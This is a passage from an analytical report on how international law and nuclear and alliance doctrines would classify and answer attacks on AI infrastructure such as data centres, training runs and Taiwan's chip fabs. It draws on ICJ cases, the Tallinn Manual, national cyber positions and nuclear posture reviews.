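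The United States had the burden of proving that Iran was responsible, and the Court found its evidence insufficient. Investigators had not recovered fragments of the missile, the satellite images were unclear, and the main witness gave his account ten years after the event. Other mines near the warship's route had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A government would find this standard even harder to meet after a cyberattack, especially if its best evidence came from spies. No court will rule in the few days a government has to decide how to respond, and this judgment came 16 years after the first strike. But allies deciding whether to help would have similar doubts about the evidence.

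The judges also held that an attack on one of the ships, the *Texaco Caribbean*, was not in itself an attack on the United States, because the ship belonged to an American company but did not fly the American flag.

The US government had argued that the missile was the latest in a series of Iranian attacks. The Court considered the incidents together and still did not find an armed attack, but this approach left open the possibility that small attacks could add up to one in another case. The Court wanted evidence that the incidents were aimed at the United States, and a missile fired from over 100 km away could not have been aimed at a particular ship. A country that suffered two years of minor sabotage against its AI companies would have to trace enough of the incidents to one government and show that they were not ordinary crime or attacks on someone else. A single serious incident might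 be enough, since the Court did not rule out that mining one warship could be an armed attack.

A state that has suffered an armed attack may respond only in ways that are necessary and proportionate. The United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, and its forces attacked one of them as a "target of opportunity". The Court took both facts as signs that the strikes were not necessary. It also found the 1988 operation disproportionate to the damage to one ship, which did not sink and lost no crew. After an attack on its data centre, a state therefore could not justify striking the rival's AI sites merely because it already wanted them gone.

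### The Tallinn Manual's tests for cyberattacks

In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a NATO member. Government lawyers had no ready answer to whether the attacks were a use of force. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, brought together legal experts, who published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and an expanded version, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017. The manual is not binding, since only states can make international law, but many governments have borrowed from it. UN expert groups that included all five permanent members of the Security Council have agreed that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations.

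The manual does not treat peacetime cyber espionage as illegal in itself, but the way a state carries it out may be. For example, if a spy shuts down a power station to get at its files, the shutdown is illegal.

The next rule protects sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. The experts agreed that a state breaks this rule if its cyber operation causes physical damage in another country, and that it can also break the rule by disabling equipment there. They disagreed about intrusions that do neither. According to the European Society of International Law, most states that have stated a position accept that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule there, so it would need another ground to call an intrusion unlawful.

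Intervention is more serious because it involves coercion. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court defined it as using coercion in matters that each state has the right to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

A cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. The Tallinn Manual takes this test from the Nicaragua judgment, which applied it only to armed attacks. For doubtful cases, the manual lists factors that states are likely to weigh, including how severe the harm was, how quickly and directly it followed, how deeply the attacker got into the victim's systems, how measurable the damage is, and whether the operation was military in character. Only severity can settle the question by itself. A deep intrusion that causes only inconvenience is unlikely to count as force, but an attack that cripples a national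 economy might.

An armed attack has to meet the same test at a higher level. An attack that causes deaths, injuries or destruction on a large enough scale plainly qualifies. The experts disagree about whether an attack qualifies if it does enormous harm without any of these, such as one that crashes a major stock exchange.

### What governments have said

By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own positions on how international law applies to cyberattacks, according to a survey reported by ComplexDiscovery. Ten more relied on a joint European Union declaration of November 2024, and five, including Turkey, had published nothing. The 55 members of the African Union adopted a common position in January 2024.

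Governments agree on the clearest cases. In 2012, Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyberattack that does the kind of physical damage a bomb or missile would should also count as a use of force. The African Union makes a similar comparison with conventional violence. Poland gives the example of permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and New Zealand says that disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling would be an armed attack if it led to serious damage and deaths.

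Governments differ over attacks that do no physical damage. The table, drawn mainly from Schmitt and Pakkam's survey, shows how far five governments have said they might go in classifying such attacks.

| Government | Harm without physical damage | Gravest class it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | An attack on the nation's economy, in certain circumstances | Armed attack |
| Norway (2021) | Severe disabling of critical infrastructure | Armed attack |
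| Norway (2021) | Sabotage of the banking system, or other widespread economic disruption | Use of force |
| Netherlands (2019) | Very serious financial or economic effects | Use of force |
| Denmark (2023) | A failure of the financial system that causes significant economic damage | Use of force |
| Italy (2021) | Interruption of essential services | Use of force |

France goes furthest in counting economic harm toward an armed attack. The Dutch government says there is no international consensus that an attack with very serious but non-physical consequences can be an armed attack. Hines's *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks* also finds no agreed way to apply the UN Charter to such attacks.

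All of these governments use phrases such as "may" or "cannot be ruled out", which allow a response without promising one. Governments also haven't applied the statements to real events. According to one national statement collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, no state is known to have accused another of breaking the ban on force with a cyberattack. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

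The threshold may fall as countries depend more on computing. Estonia's president said in 2019 that the growing use of digital services "can also lower the threshold for harmful effects". The test depends on what the attack does to the target country, and a country that runs its hospitals and tax office on AI models would suffer more from losing a data centre than one that uses them for advertising.

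### Stolen weights, a power cut and a missile

Stealing model weights is espionage, since it destroys nothing and coerces nobody. The weights may be worth billions of dollars, but the loss comes from a competitor having them too. France might still object. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)*, its published position treats the extent of an intrusion as relevant to whether a cyberattack has broken international law. Other states may see a breach of sovereignty if the thieves disable machines while breaking in.

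A government that treated the theft as sabotage and damaged the thief's computers in response could be committing the more serious breach of international law.

A missile strike that destroys a chip fab is a use of force, and it is much more serious than a frontier incident. If the fab is in Taiwan, however, Article 51 of the UN Charter is harder to apply, because it refers to an armed attack on a member of the United Nations. Taiwan is not a member, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and would call the strike an internal matter. Lawyers who disagree argue that the ban on force also protects a territory that has governed itself for decades, even if others do not recognise it as a state. The US government would need this argument and a request from Taipei to justify fighting on Taiwan's behalf. It could not easily claim that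 American companies' loss of their supplier was an armed attack on the United States.

International law would offer little guidance to a state that saw the loss of the fab as a threat to its survival. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said it could not conclude whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The court did not define such a case, but it confirmed that any self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. It would be very hard to show that a nuclear response to the destruction of a factory met those conditions.

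A cyberattack on a data centre's power supply is probably not a use of force if the power comes back and nothing has broken. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Cyber operation against the power grid* considers a similar case and calls it doubtful that interference without physical damage or injury would qualify. Italy might consider it a use of force if essential services stopped. The toolkit adds that the answer would make little practical difference, because the victim could not respond in self-defence unless the operation was also grave enough to be an armed attack.

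An attack that wrecks large power transformers is a use of force on almost any view, because it causes physical damage. Norway might call it an armed attack if losing the transformers disabled critical infrastructure. Cutting power to a chip fab can also cause physical damage, by spoiling wafers, even if the attacker never touches the factory.

The hospital blackout is harder to classify because the deaths are indirect. Australia would count direct and indirect consequences that the attacker could reasonably have expected, and the United States looks for deaths that "proximately result" from the operation. An attacker who cut off a substation serving a city could expect hospitals to lose power, but might also expect their generators to work. Lawyers have not settled how close the link has to be, or whether the attacker must have intended the harm. Russell Buchan of the University of Reading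 examines both questions in a study of Article 2(4).

A state that suffers an armed attack by computer may respond by other means. Poland points out that otherwise an attacker with few computer networks of its own would have little to fear. So if the blackout counted as an armed attack, the victim could lawfully respond with missiles, provided the response was necessary and proportionate.

### A ruined training run

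The law is least certain when an attacker secretly spoils a training run without damaging any equipment. Corn and Jensen studied a similar case, in which the United States corrupts the data that China uses to train AI. They concluded that this is unlikely to be a use of force, and found no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. On their view, a carefully designed operation might not break international law.

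The main argument against calling the sabotage of a training run a use of force is that force normally involves physical harm, and here the chips still work. The harm that does occur appears slowly and is hard to measure. Some governments accept that economic damage could count as force, but they have in mind a failing banking system or widespread disruption. One company's wasted run is much smaller, even if it cost a billion dollars.

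The other side can start from the Nicaragua judgment, in which the Court treated arming and training rebels as a use of force, even though the state responsible had not fired a shot. The Tallinn experts inferred that force does not have to cause injury or damage directly. France lists criteria for judging whether an operation that does no physical damage is a use of force, including who carried it out, how far they got in, what effects they intended and what they targeted. A foreign military unit that penetrated a government laboratory and crippled a model meant for air defence would meet most of these criteria, while the same operation against a company's shopping assistant would meet few.

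A six-month delay alone would probably not put the operation in the same legal category as a bombing, because the usual comparison is with a bomb's physical consequences. A victim might argue that a bomb would have caused the same delay, but it would also have destroyed buildings and chips and might have killed the night shift. Separate rules on targets apply in wartime, and states have not settled whether data is an object that those rules protect. A report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026) sets out both narrow and broad national views on the question.

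The classification could change later. Suppose the attacker plants a fault that nobody notices, and the model later runs part of a power grid and causes a blackout that kills people. The operation would then have physical effects, perhaps two years after the intrusion. The victim would have to show that the planted fault, and not an ordinary error, caused the blackout.

Sabotage that does not count as force may still be an unlawful intervention. Corn and Jensen say this depends on the attacker's intent. Corrupting data to dictate another government's decisions, or to deprive it of a choice that belongs to it, could be coercion. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether the matter belongs to the state at all. Supporters of MAIM want sabotage, and the threat of it, to make rivals give up dangerous projects. This is awkward for MAIM, because an attack meant to force that decision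 is easier to call coercion than one meant only to gain a few months.

Most attacks that ruin a training run would probably count as sabotage short of a use of force, and possibly as a breach of sovereignty or an unlawful intervention. Calling such an attack a use of force is plausible only when the target is a military or other vital state project, and no government has yet made that claim about a real incident.

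### A company's data centre on another state's soil

If a third country attacks an American company's data centre in the Gulf, the host state is the main victim. According to a Dutch government position in the Cyber Policy Portal, a state has exclusive authority over the physical parts of cyberspace in its territory, which include a data centre's servers, whoever owns them. Just Security concluded that Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had begun an armed conflict between Iran and those two states.

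The *Texaco Caribbean* ruling suggests that American ownership alone would not make a strike on AI infrastructure in another country an attack on the United States. The United States could still help the host country defend itself, but only if the host said it had suffered an armed attack and asked for help. A host that wanted to avoid a wider war could decline to ask.

The US government could also argue that the target was part of its armed forces, since an attack on a state's forces abroad can be an attack on that state. The Court accepted that this might be true of the mined warship. The comparison with the ship would be quite close if American forces ran a data centre on a base in the Gulf, but weaker for a commercial building where the military rents some computing alongside banks and video services. The United States could also point to harm at home, for example if patients died because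 American hospitals relied on the servers. No court has ruled on either argument in a case about a data centre.

Iran's armed forces declared in 2020 that the ban on force protects vital national infrastructure, "whether owned by the public or private sector". Iran would therefore find it difficult to argue that a data centre loses protection simply because a company owns it.

### Responses below the armed attack line

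The mildest response is retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary cooperation. A state can use retorsion even if the other side has broken no rule, so it can respond to espionage this way.

A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has already breached international law. Under the rules drawn up by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must aim to make the offender stop or make reparation, not to punish it. The victim should normally demand compliance first, but it can act at once if its rights are in urgent danger. After an unlawful cyberattack on a data centre, the victim might suspend a technology agreement or disrupt the computers used in the attack, as long as the disruption did not amount to a use of force.

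Countermeasures require an earlier breach, so it matters whether ruining a training run was unlawful. If it was a prohibited intervention, the victim may hack back within these limits. If it was lawful, as Corn and Jensen argue such sabotage can be, the victim can use only retorsion, and hacking back may itself be a breach. A victim that hacks back against the wrong country also commits a breach, even if it acted in good faith.

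A state that cannot identify the attacker may be able to plead necessity. This plea can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm the essential interests of others. A government might use it to justify disabling servers in an uninvolved country while those servers were being used to shut down the government's own power grid. A delay to a commercial AI project would rarely be serious enough.

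### Striking before an attack

Some states may want to attack a rival's AI project before it has harmed anyone. The classic test for such an attack dates from 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

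Governments that accept anticipatory self-defence usually trace it to this formula. Others read Article 51 literally and say an armed attack must have occurred first. The Nicaragua judgment expressly left the question open. The United States and Australia refer to imminent threats in their statements on cyberattacks.

Most of the Tallinn experts read imminence more loosely than Webster did. They would let a state act at its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack were some way off, as long as the other side was clearly committed to attacking. This reading is the most useful one for a government worried about AI, because it might argue that it would never get another chance to act once a rival's systems had begun to improve themselves.

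The closest precedent for such a strike is Israel's destruction of Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel said that the reactor would produce nuclear weapons for use against it, and that it had to strike before the fuel was loaded because a later attack would spread radiation. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The resolution also recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour, but said it did so because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. That left some room to argue that a similar strike might be lawful after diplomacy had failed.

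An AI project is a weaker case than Osirak. The route from a reactor to a bomb is fairly well understood, whereas a large training run may have no military purpose. Building a capability is also different from deciding to use it. In Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that no general rule limits a state's armaments except limits the state has accepted, so a state does not commit an armed attack merely by becoming more powerful. Existing law therefore gives little support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be an act of war. Corn and Jensen considered China's AI development specifically and found it "extremely unlikely" to qualify as an imminent armed attack.

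A state could meet the imminence requirement for attacking a rival's AI project only if it had strong evidence that the rival had decided to use the finished system in an armed attack, such as a strike to disable the first state's nuclear forces, that the system would soon be capable of this, and that no later or milder step would prevent the attack. Evidence that the rival was about to build superintelligence would not be enough, because it might still be possible to stop an attack after the system was built.

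Several proposals would relax this. Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that AI systems with physical bodies should be able to authorise self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call highly provocative. Lubin (2025) proposes in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that international law regulate disruptive military technology while states are still developing it, instead of waiting for a conflict.

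The most direct proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would limit large training runs and move AI chips into declared sites that other states could inspect and, if necessary, disable. It claims that self-defence under Article 51 can include pre-emptive action against superintelligence, and cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran. *Protective Actions*, a version on the If Anyone Builds It website, would allow such action on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, even in a country that had not signed.

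States that joined the treaty could agree in advance to some kinds of enforcement on their own territory, under the Charter's exception for consent. They could not consent on behalf of a country that stayed out, and the Charter prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. The strikes on Iran do not settle the law, since states can break a rule without changing it. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the later American campaign against Iran had neither Security Council authorisation nor a valid claim of self-defence. A government determined to stop a rival's AI project might attack anyway, but the rival would then have a strong claim to be the victim of an armed attack and could lawfully use force to defend itself.

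## What governments have declared about nuclear and alliance responses

International law limits how a state may respond to an attack, and the state's declaratory policy (what it publicly says it would do) gives rivals some idea of how it might respond in practice. The most serious warnings are in nuclear doctrines, which describe when states might use nuclear weapons. The American, Russian, Chinese, British and French statements on nuclear use do not name data centres or chip fabs. An attack on one would be covered only if it fit general terms such as "infrastructure", "strategic" or "critical", and the attacked state would decide whether it did.

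### The United States

The US government has long said that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) says these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". According to the review, such attacks include, but are not limited to, those on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and those on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or attack warning systems.

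At a 2018 briefing, the Pentagon described the new wording on extreme circumstances as a clarification of long-standing policy. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, called the change unprecedented because it greatly widened what counted as extreme. Air & Space Forces Magazine took the wording to cover a crippling cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid.

A large American data centre is plainly infrastructure, but the review does not define "significant" or "strategic", so it is unclear which attacks on one would qualify. Destroying one campus would probably not be enough, but a campaign that wrecked several of the largest and blacked out nearby cities might be. The review also mentions partners, which could cover Taiwan's chip fabs, since American officials often call Taiwan a partner even though no treaty obliges the United States to defend it. Stealing model weights or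 secretly sabotaging a training run would not qualify on any natural reading.

The Biden administration narrowed the wording. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) states that nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", and drops the earlier examples. A Pentagon official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy* confirmed that the review gave no definition or examples, and said the bar for nuclear use in such cases was very high. The administration had considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or declaring that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, but rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage".

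The identity of the attacker also matters. In both reviews, the United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with their obligations under it. The 2022 review adds that the United States relies on its superior non-nuclear forces to deter regional aggression by Iran while Iran has no nuclear weapon. The nuclear threat would therefore not cover an Iranian strike on a Gulf data centre. By contrast, the review warns that North Korea could carry out "rapid strategic attacks in East Asia" without using nuclear weapons, and gives American nuclear weapons a role in deterring them. Such an attack could hit South Korea's memory-chip factories, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

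The current American position is less clear. Under Secretary of Defense Elbridge Colby told the Senate in March that there would be no new posture review, and praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). The Pentagon is conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead. In August, Colby and the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). It is unclear whether that means keeping the latest published wording, from 2022, or the 2018 wording that Colby prefers. The difference matters for AI infrastructure because only the 2018 review names civilian infrastructure. A cautious rival would assume that the broader 2018 version applies.

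The finished review may not settle the question, because Colby said the government would not publish it (Breaking Defense, 2026). He wants more "limited options" for nuclear use, which probably means more tactical weapons, with shorter ranges and smaller yields. He argues that a president might refuse to carry out a threat whose consequences far outweighed what was at stake. After a devastating attack on infrastructure, a threat of one small nuclear strike would be easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a November letter in which two Democratic senators warned that leaders may see such weapons as more "usable", which would make nuclear war more likely.

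### Russia

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The table compares its conditions for nuclear use, from the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), with those in the previous version, from CNA's translation, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020).

| Condition | 2020 | 2024 | Could an attack on AI infrastructure fit? |
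|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies | Included | Included | Yes, if the attacker used ballistic missiles |
| Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Included | Widened to Russian forces and facilities abroad | Only if the attacker used such weapons |
| Action against critical state or military facilities | If losing them could disrupt a nuclear response | Much the same | Only if nuclear forces depended on the site |
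| Conventional aggression | If it threatened "the very existence of the state" | If it creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, now including that of Belarus | Only in an extreme case |
| Mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border | Absent | Added | Yes, whatever the target |

These conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it, and the president decides. The condition on critical facilities comes closest to covering an attack on a data centre, but whether it applies depends on what the site does. Losing an ordinary commercial data centre would not disrupt a nuclear response, but losing one that processed radar data for the nuclear forces might.

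The condition on mass launches is much broader because it does not depend on the target, the damage or the type of warhead. A hundred drones could meet it whether they were flying towards a data centre near Moscow or towards missile silos. The doctrine does not specify how many aircraft or drones make a launch "massive".

In practice, Ukraine has sent drones and missiles into Russia for years without provoking a nuclear response. After Ukraine attacked Russian data centres in 2026, Putin said retaliation was already under way, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). The Polish research institute PISM had argued in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* that Russia lowered its declared nuclear threshold to intimidate NATO, and that the change did not make nuclear use in the current war more likely.

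Russian officials still cite the doctrine as a warning. In November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article about it in a law journal. Rutkovskaya (2026), in *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара*, reports his view that massed non-nuclear air attacks capable of causing technological, ecological or social disasters raise the question of using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. This goes further than the doctrine, which lists attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities among the risks that deterrence should address, separately from the conditions for nuclear use. On Medvedev's reading, a strike on a nuclear power station that supplied a data centre could be much more dangerous than a strike on the data centre itself.

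Medvedev also wrote that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which the doctrine allowed nuclear use, but that Moscow saw no "direct necessity" for it yet. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, sees his threats as part of a Kremlin campaign to frighten Western governments, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026). Other officials have sounded calmer. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October that Russia did not intend to use nuclear weapons against European countries because this would contradict its doctrine, according to Vedomosti's *Песков* (2026).

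The doctrine could also affect data centres outside Russia. It directs nuclear deterrence at states that provide territory or "resources" for aggression against Russia, and treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it. If Ukraine used software running in a NATO country to plan a strike, Moscow might argue that the host country had supplied a resource. Supplying a resource would not by itself meet any published condition for nuclear use, but Russia could threaten the host.

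### China, Britain and France

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack or cyberattack on Chinese AI infrastructure, however destructive.

Foreign analysts have long debated whether China's no-first-use pledge has unstated exceptions. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for China's missile force, discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatened conventional attacks on targets such as nuclear power stations, dams or major cities. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found some ambiguity in Chinese writings about conventional attacks on nuclear forces, but expected China to keep its pledge. The Pentagon was more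 suspicious in its 2024 report on China's military, judging that China would probably consider nuclear use if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command systems, or had effects comparable to those of a nuclear strike.

This is an estimate by China's main rival, and Beijing has announced no such exception. Even if the estimate is right, the exception would cover a data centre only if nuclear command depended on it or if the attack did extraordinary damage. An American planner could not safely rely on the pledge when choosing targets, but has no good reason to think China would abandon the pledge over the loss of a commercial AI campus.

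Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of its NATO allies, and deliberately leaves those circumstances undefined. Its 2021 defence review promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to reconsider if "emerging technologies" came to have an impact comparable to weapons of mass destruction. That exception depends on the attacker's weapon, not the target, so it applies more naturally to an attack carried out by AI than to an attack on a data centre.

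France reserves nuclear weapons for its "vital interests", which the president interprets. In 2006 President Jacques Chirac said that the interests France had to protect included guaranteeing its "strategic supplies", and that an attack on those supplies could fall within its vital interests, depending on the consequences. A future president could try to apply this to chips, though a nuclear threat over an interrupted chip supply would be very hard to believe.

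### NATO and other alliances

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. The article does not commit any ally to a military response, nuclear or otherwise.

At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO leaders agreed that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In Brussels in 2021 they added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. Their 2022 strategy confirmed that either a single cyber operation or a series could reach that level. The 2021 addition matters for AI companies because a rival might prefer a year of small intrusions to one large attack. The allies would face the same problem of proof as in the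 *Oil Platforms* case.

NATO has not published a threshold in money, deaths or hours of lost service. It decides by consensus, so one doubtful ally could block a joint declaration, though the others could still help the victim. NATO leaders said in 2023 that any deliberate attack on allies' critical infrastructure would meet a "united and determined response". The statement covers both sabotage and missiles but leaves open whether the response would be military.

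Whether NATO's guarantee covers a data centre depends more on its location than on its owner. The guarantee covers an American company's data centre in Norway but not one in Ireland, which hosts many such sites, because Ireland is not a member. It also does not cover the Gulf or Taiwan. The United States has other commitments in some of these regions. It also agreed with Japan in 2019 that a cyberattack could in certain circumstances trigger their defence treaty, which could therefore protect Japanese chip fabs.

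The US commitment to Qatar is especially relevant because it explicitly covers infrastructure. In an executive order in October 2025, Trump declared that the US would regard an armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security. The order mentions diplomatic, economic and, if necessary, military measures. A data centre might well count as critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't define the term, and a later president could revoke the order.

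### Data centres that serve nuclear forces

The American and Russian nuclear doctrines are most specific about attacks that weaken a state's ability to detect or respond to a nuclear strike. A single military program running in a data centre could bring the centre under these provisions. This is a form of entanglement, in which nuclear command or warning systems share facilities with civilian or conventional military ones.

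James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studied the problem in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). One of his main examples was American early-warning satellites, which can detect a nuclear missile launch but also help defend against conventional missiles in a regional war. China or Russia might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, without intending to start a nuclear war, but the United States would still lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

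Acton described three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

- In **misinterpreted warning**, the victim takes an attack meant to win a conventional battle for preparation for a nuclear strike.
- The **damage-limitation window** is a period in which the victim can still reduce the harm from an enemy nuclear attack, for example by destroying the enemy's missiles or shooting them down. If it fears losing that ability, it may act before the window closes.
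- Under **crisis instability**, the victim fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate at all, so it may use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

He also warned that a victim could mistake cyber espionage for the start of a destructive attack, because an intruder who can copy data may also be able to disable the system. An attempt to steal model weights could therefore cause much greater alarm if the network that held them also handled warnings of missile launches.

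Militaries already use commercial clouds. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle contracts to supply cloud computing at every classification level, up to top secret. Most military computing has little to do with nuclear weapons, so whether nuclear declarations are relevant to an attack on a commercial cloud depends on the particular task it is used for.

A commercial data centre that analyses satellite photographs for a conventional campaign may become a military objective in wartime, but ordinary intelligence work is not among the examples in the 2018 American review. If the data centre combines satellite and radar data to detect missile launches, an attack on it could count as an attack on "warning and attack assessment capabilities". If it carries orders to nuclear forces, an attack could fall under the American wording on command and control, and an attack on a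 comparable Russian site could meet Russia's condition on critical facilities. The building might look the same in all three cases, and the attack might kill nobody.

The risk is easy to overstate. Companies usually keep top secret cloud services on separate sites and networks, and a sensible military would not rely on a single building for nuclear warning or command. The 2022 review describes American forces as able to survive a first attack, so a president would not have to launch them immediately. A state that lost one data centre might have time to confirm that its other systems still worked. But neither a foreign attacker nor the public would know how much backup existed.

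One remedy is to keep nuclear work out of commercial buildings and tell rivals so. Rivals would find this hard to verify, however, since no government would let them inspect its military networks. Publishing a list of the sites used for nuclear work might stop a rival from hitting one by accident, but a rival that wanted to disable those sites could use the list to find them.

A rival's AI infrastructure can also worry nuclear planners. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence far more effective. They warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. A government with such fears might see a rival's data centre as part of a system that could disarm the government, even if the rival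 considered the building civilian.

### Taiwan's chip fabs

The US government has never published a policy of defending Taiwan's chip fabs specifically, or of destroying them to keep them from China. It has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits it to supplying defensive weapons and to maintaining its own capacity to resist force against the island. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, but each time his officials said that policy had not changed.

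The 2025 US National Security Strategy says Taiwan receives attention partly because it dominates semiconductor production, but mostly because of its position between Northeast and Southeast Asia. In 2023 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told senators that a halt in TSMC's production could cost the world economy $600 billion to more than $1 trillion a year for the first several years. Damage on that scale could plausibly count as "strategic". But an attack on Taiwan's fabs would probably be part of an invasion, and the United States would be responding to the whole invasion.

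The idea that the United States might destroy the fabs itself has come mainly from people outside the executive branch. In *Broken Nest* (2021), the American academics Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, to make conquest less rewarding. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands, and compared the situation to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet. That May, Congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea of warning China that the United States would "blow up TSMC", but said he was not recommending it.

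Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwan's facilities. Chen Ming-tong, the head of the National Security Bureau, had told legislators in 2022 that destroying TSMC was unnecessary because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's machines. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, likewise said an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. If they are right, a foreign government could deny China the fabs' output without destroying them, by cutting off parts and technical support. China might still benefit from seizing the fabs if their closure hurt its rivals more than it hurt China.

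If the United States struck the fabs without Taipei's consent, it would be attacking the island it claimed to be helping. Beijing would regard the strike as an attack on Chinese territory. The threat of such a strike might make an invasion less attractive, but it could also lead Taiwanese people to doubt American protection and so weaken their will to resist.

Liang notes that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended preparing for limited nuclear use in a war over Taiwan, against Chinese troops and China's defence industrial base. The proposal is not declared policy, but it shows that factories could become nuclear targets once such a war had begun.

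### Vague threats and precise ones

Governments are mostly vague on purpose. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States openly kept "some ambiguity" about what would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and Russia's doctrine lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle. That principle was already in the 2020 version of the doctrine, although the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* lists it as new in 2024.

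The main argument for vagueness is Mueller's point about red lines, that a rival can learn from a precise threat how far it can safely go. If Washington promised a severe response to the destruction of any data centre above 500 megawatts, a rival might feel safer attacking a 400-megawatt one, or wrecking the substation outside a larger one.

However, vague threats can be hard to believe. Discussing Russia's 2020 doctrine, writers for the Russian International Affairs Council said that a state does not want to "authorize" acts below its nuclear threshold, but that others may not believe a threat that covers too much. Few governments would believe that a nuclear power would go to nuclear war over a damaged server hall. Including AI infrastructure in such a threat might weaken it, since a rival could test it with little risk.

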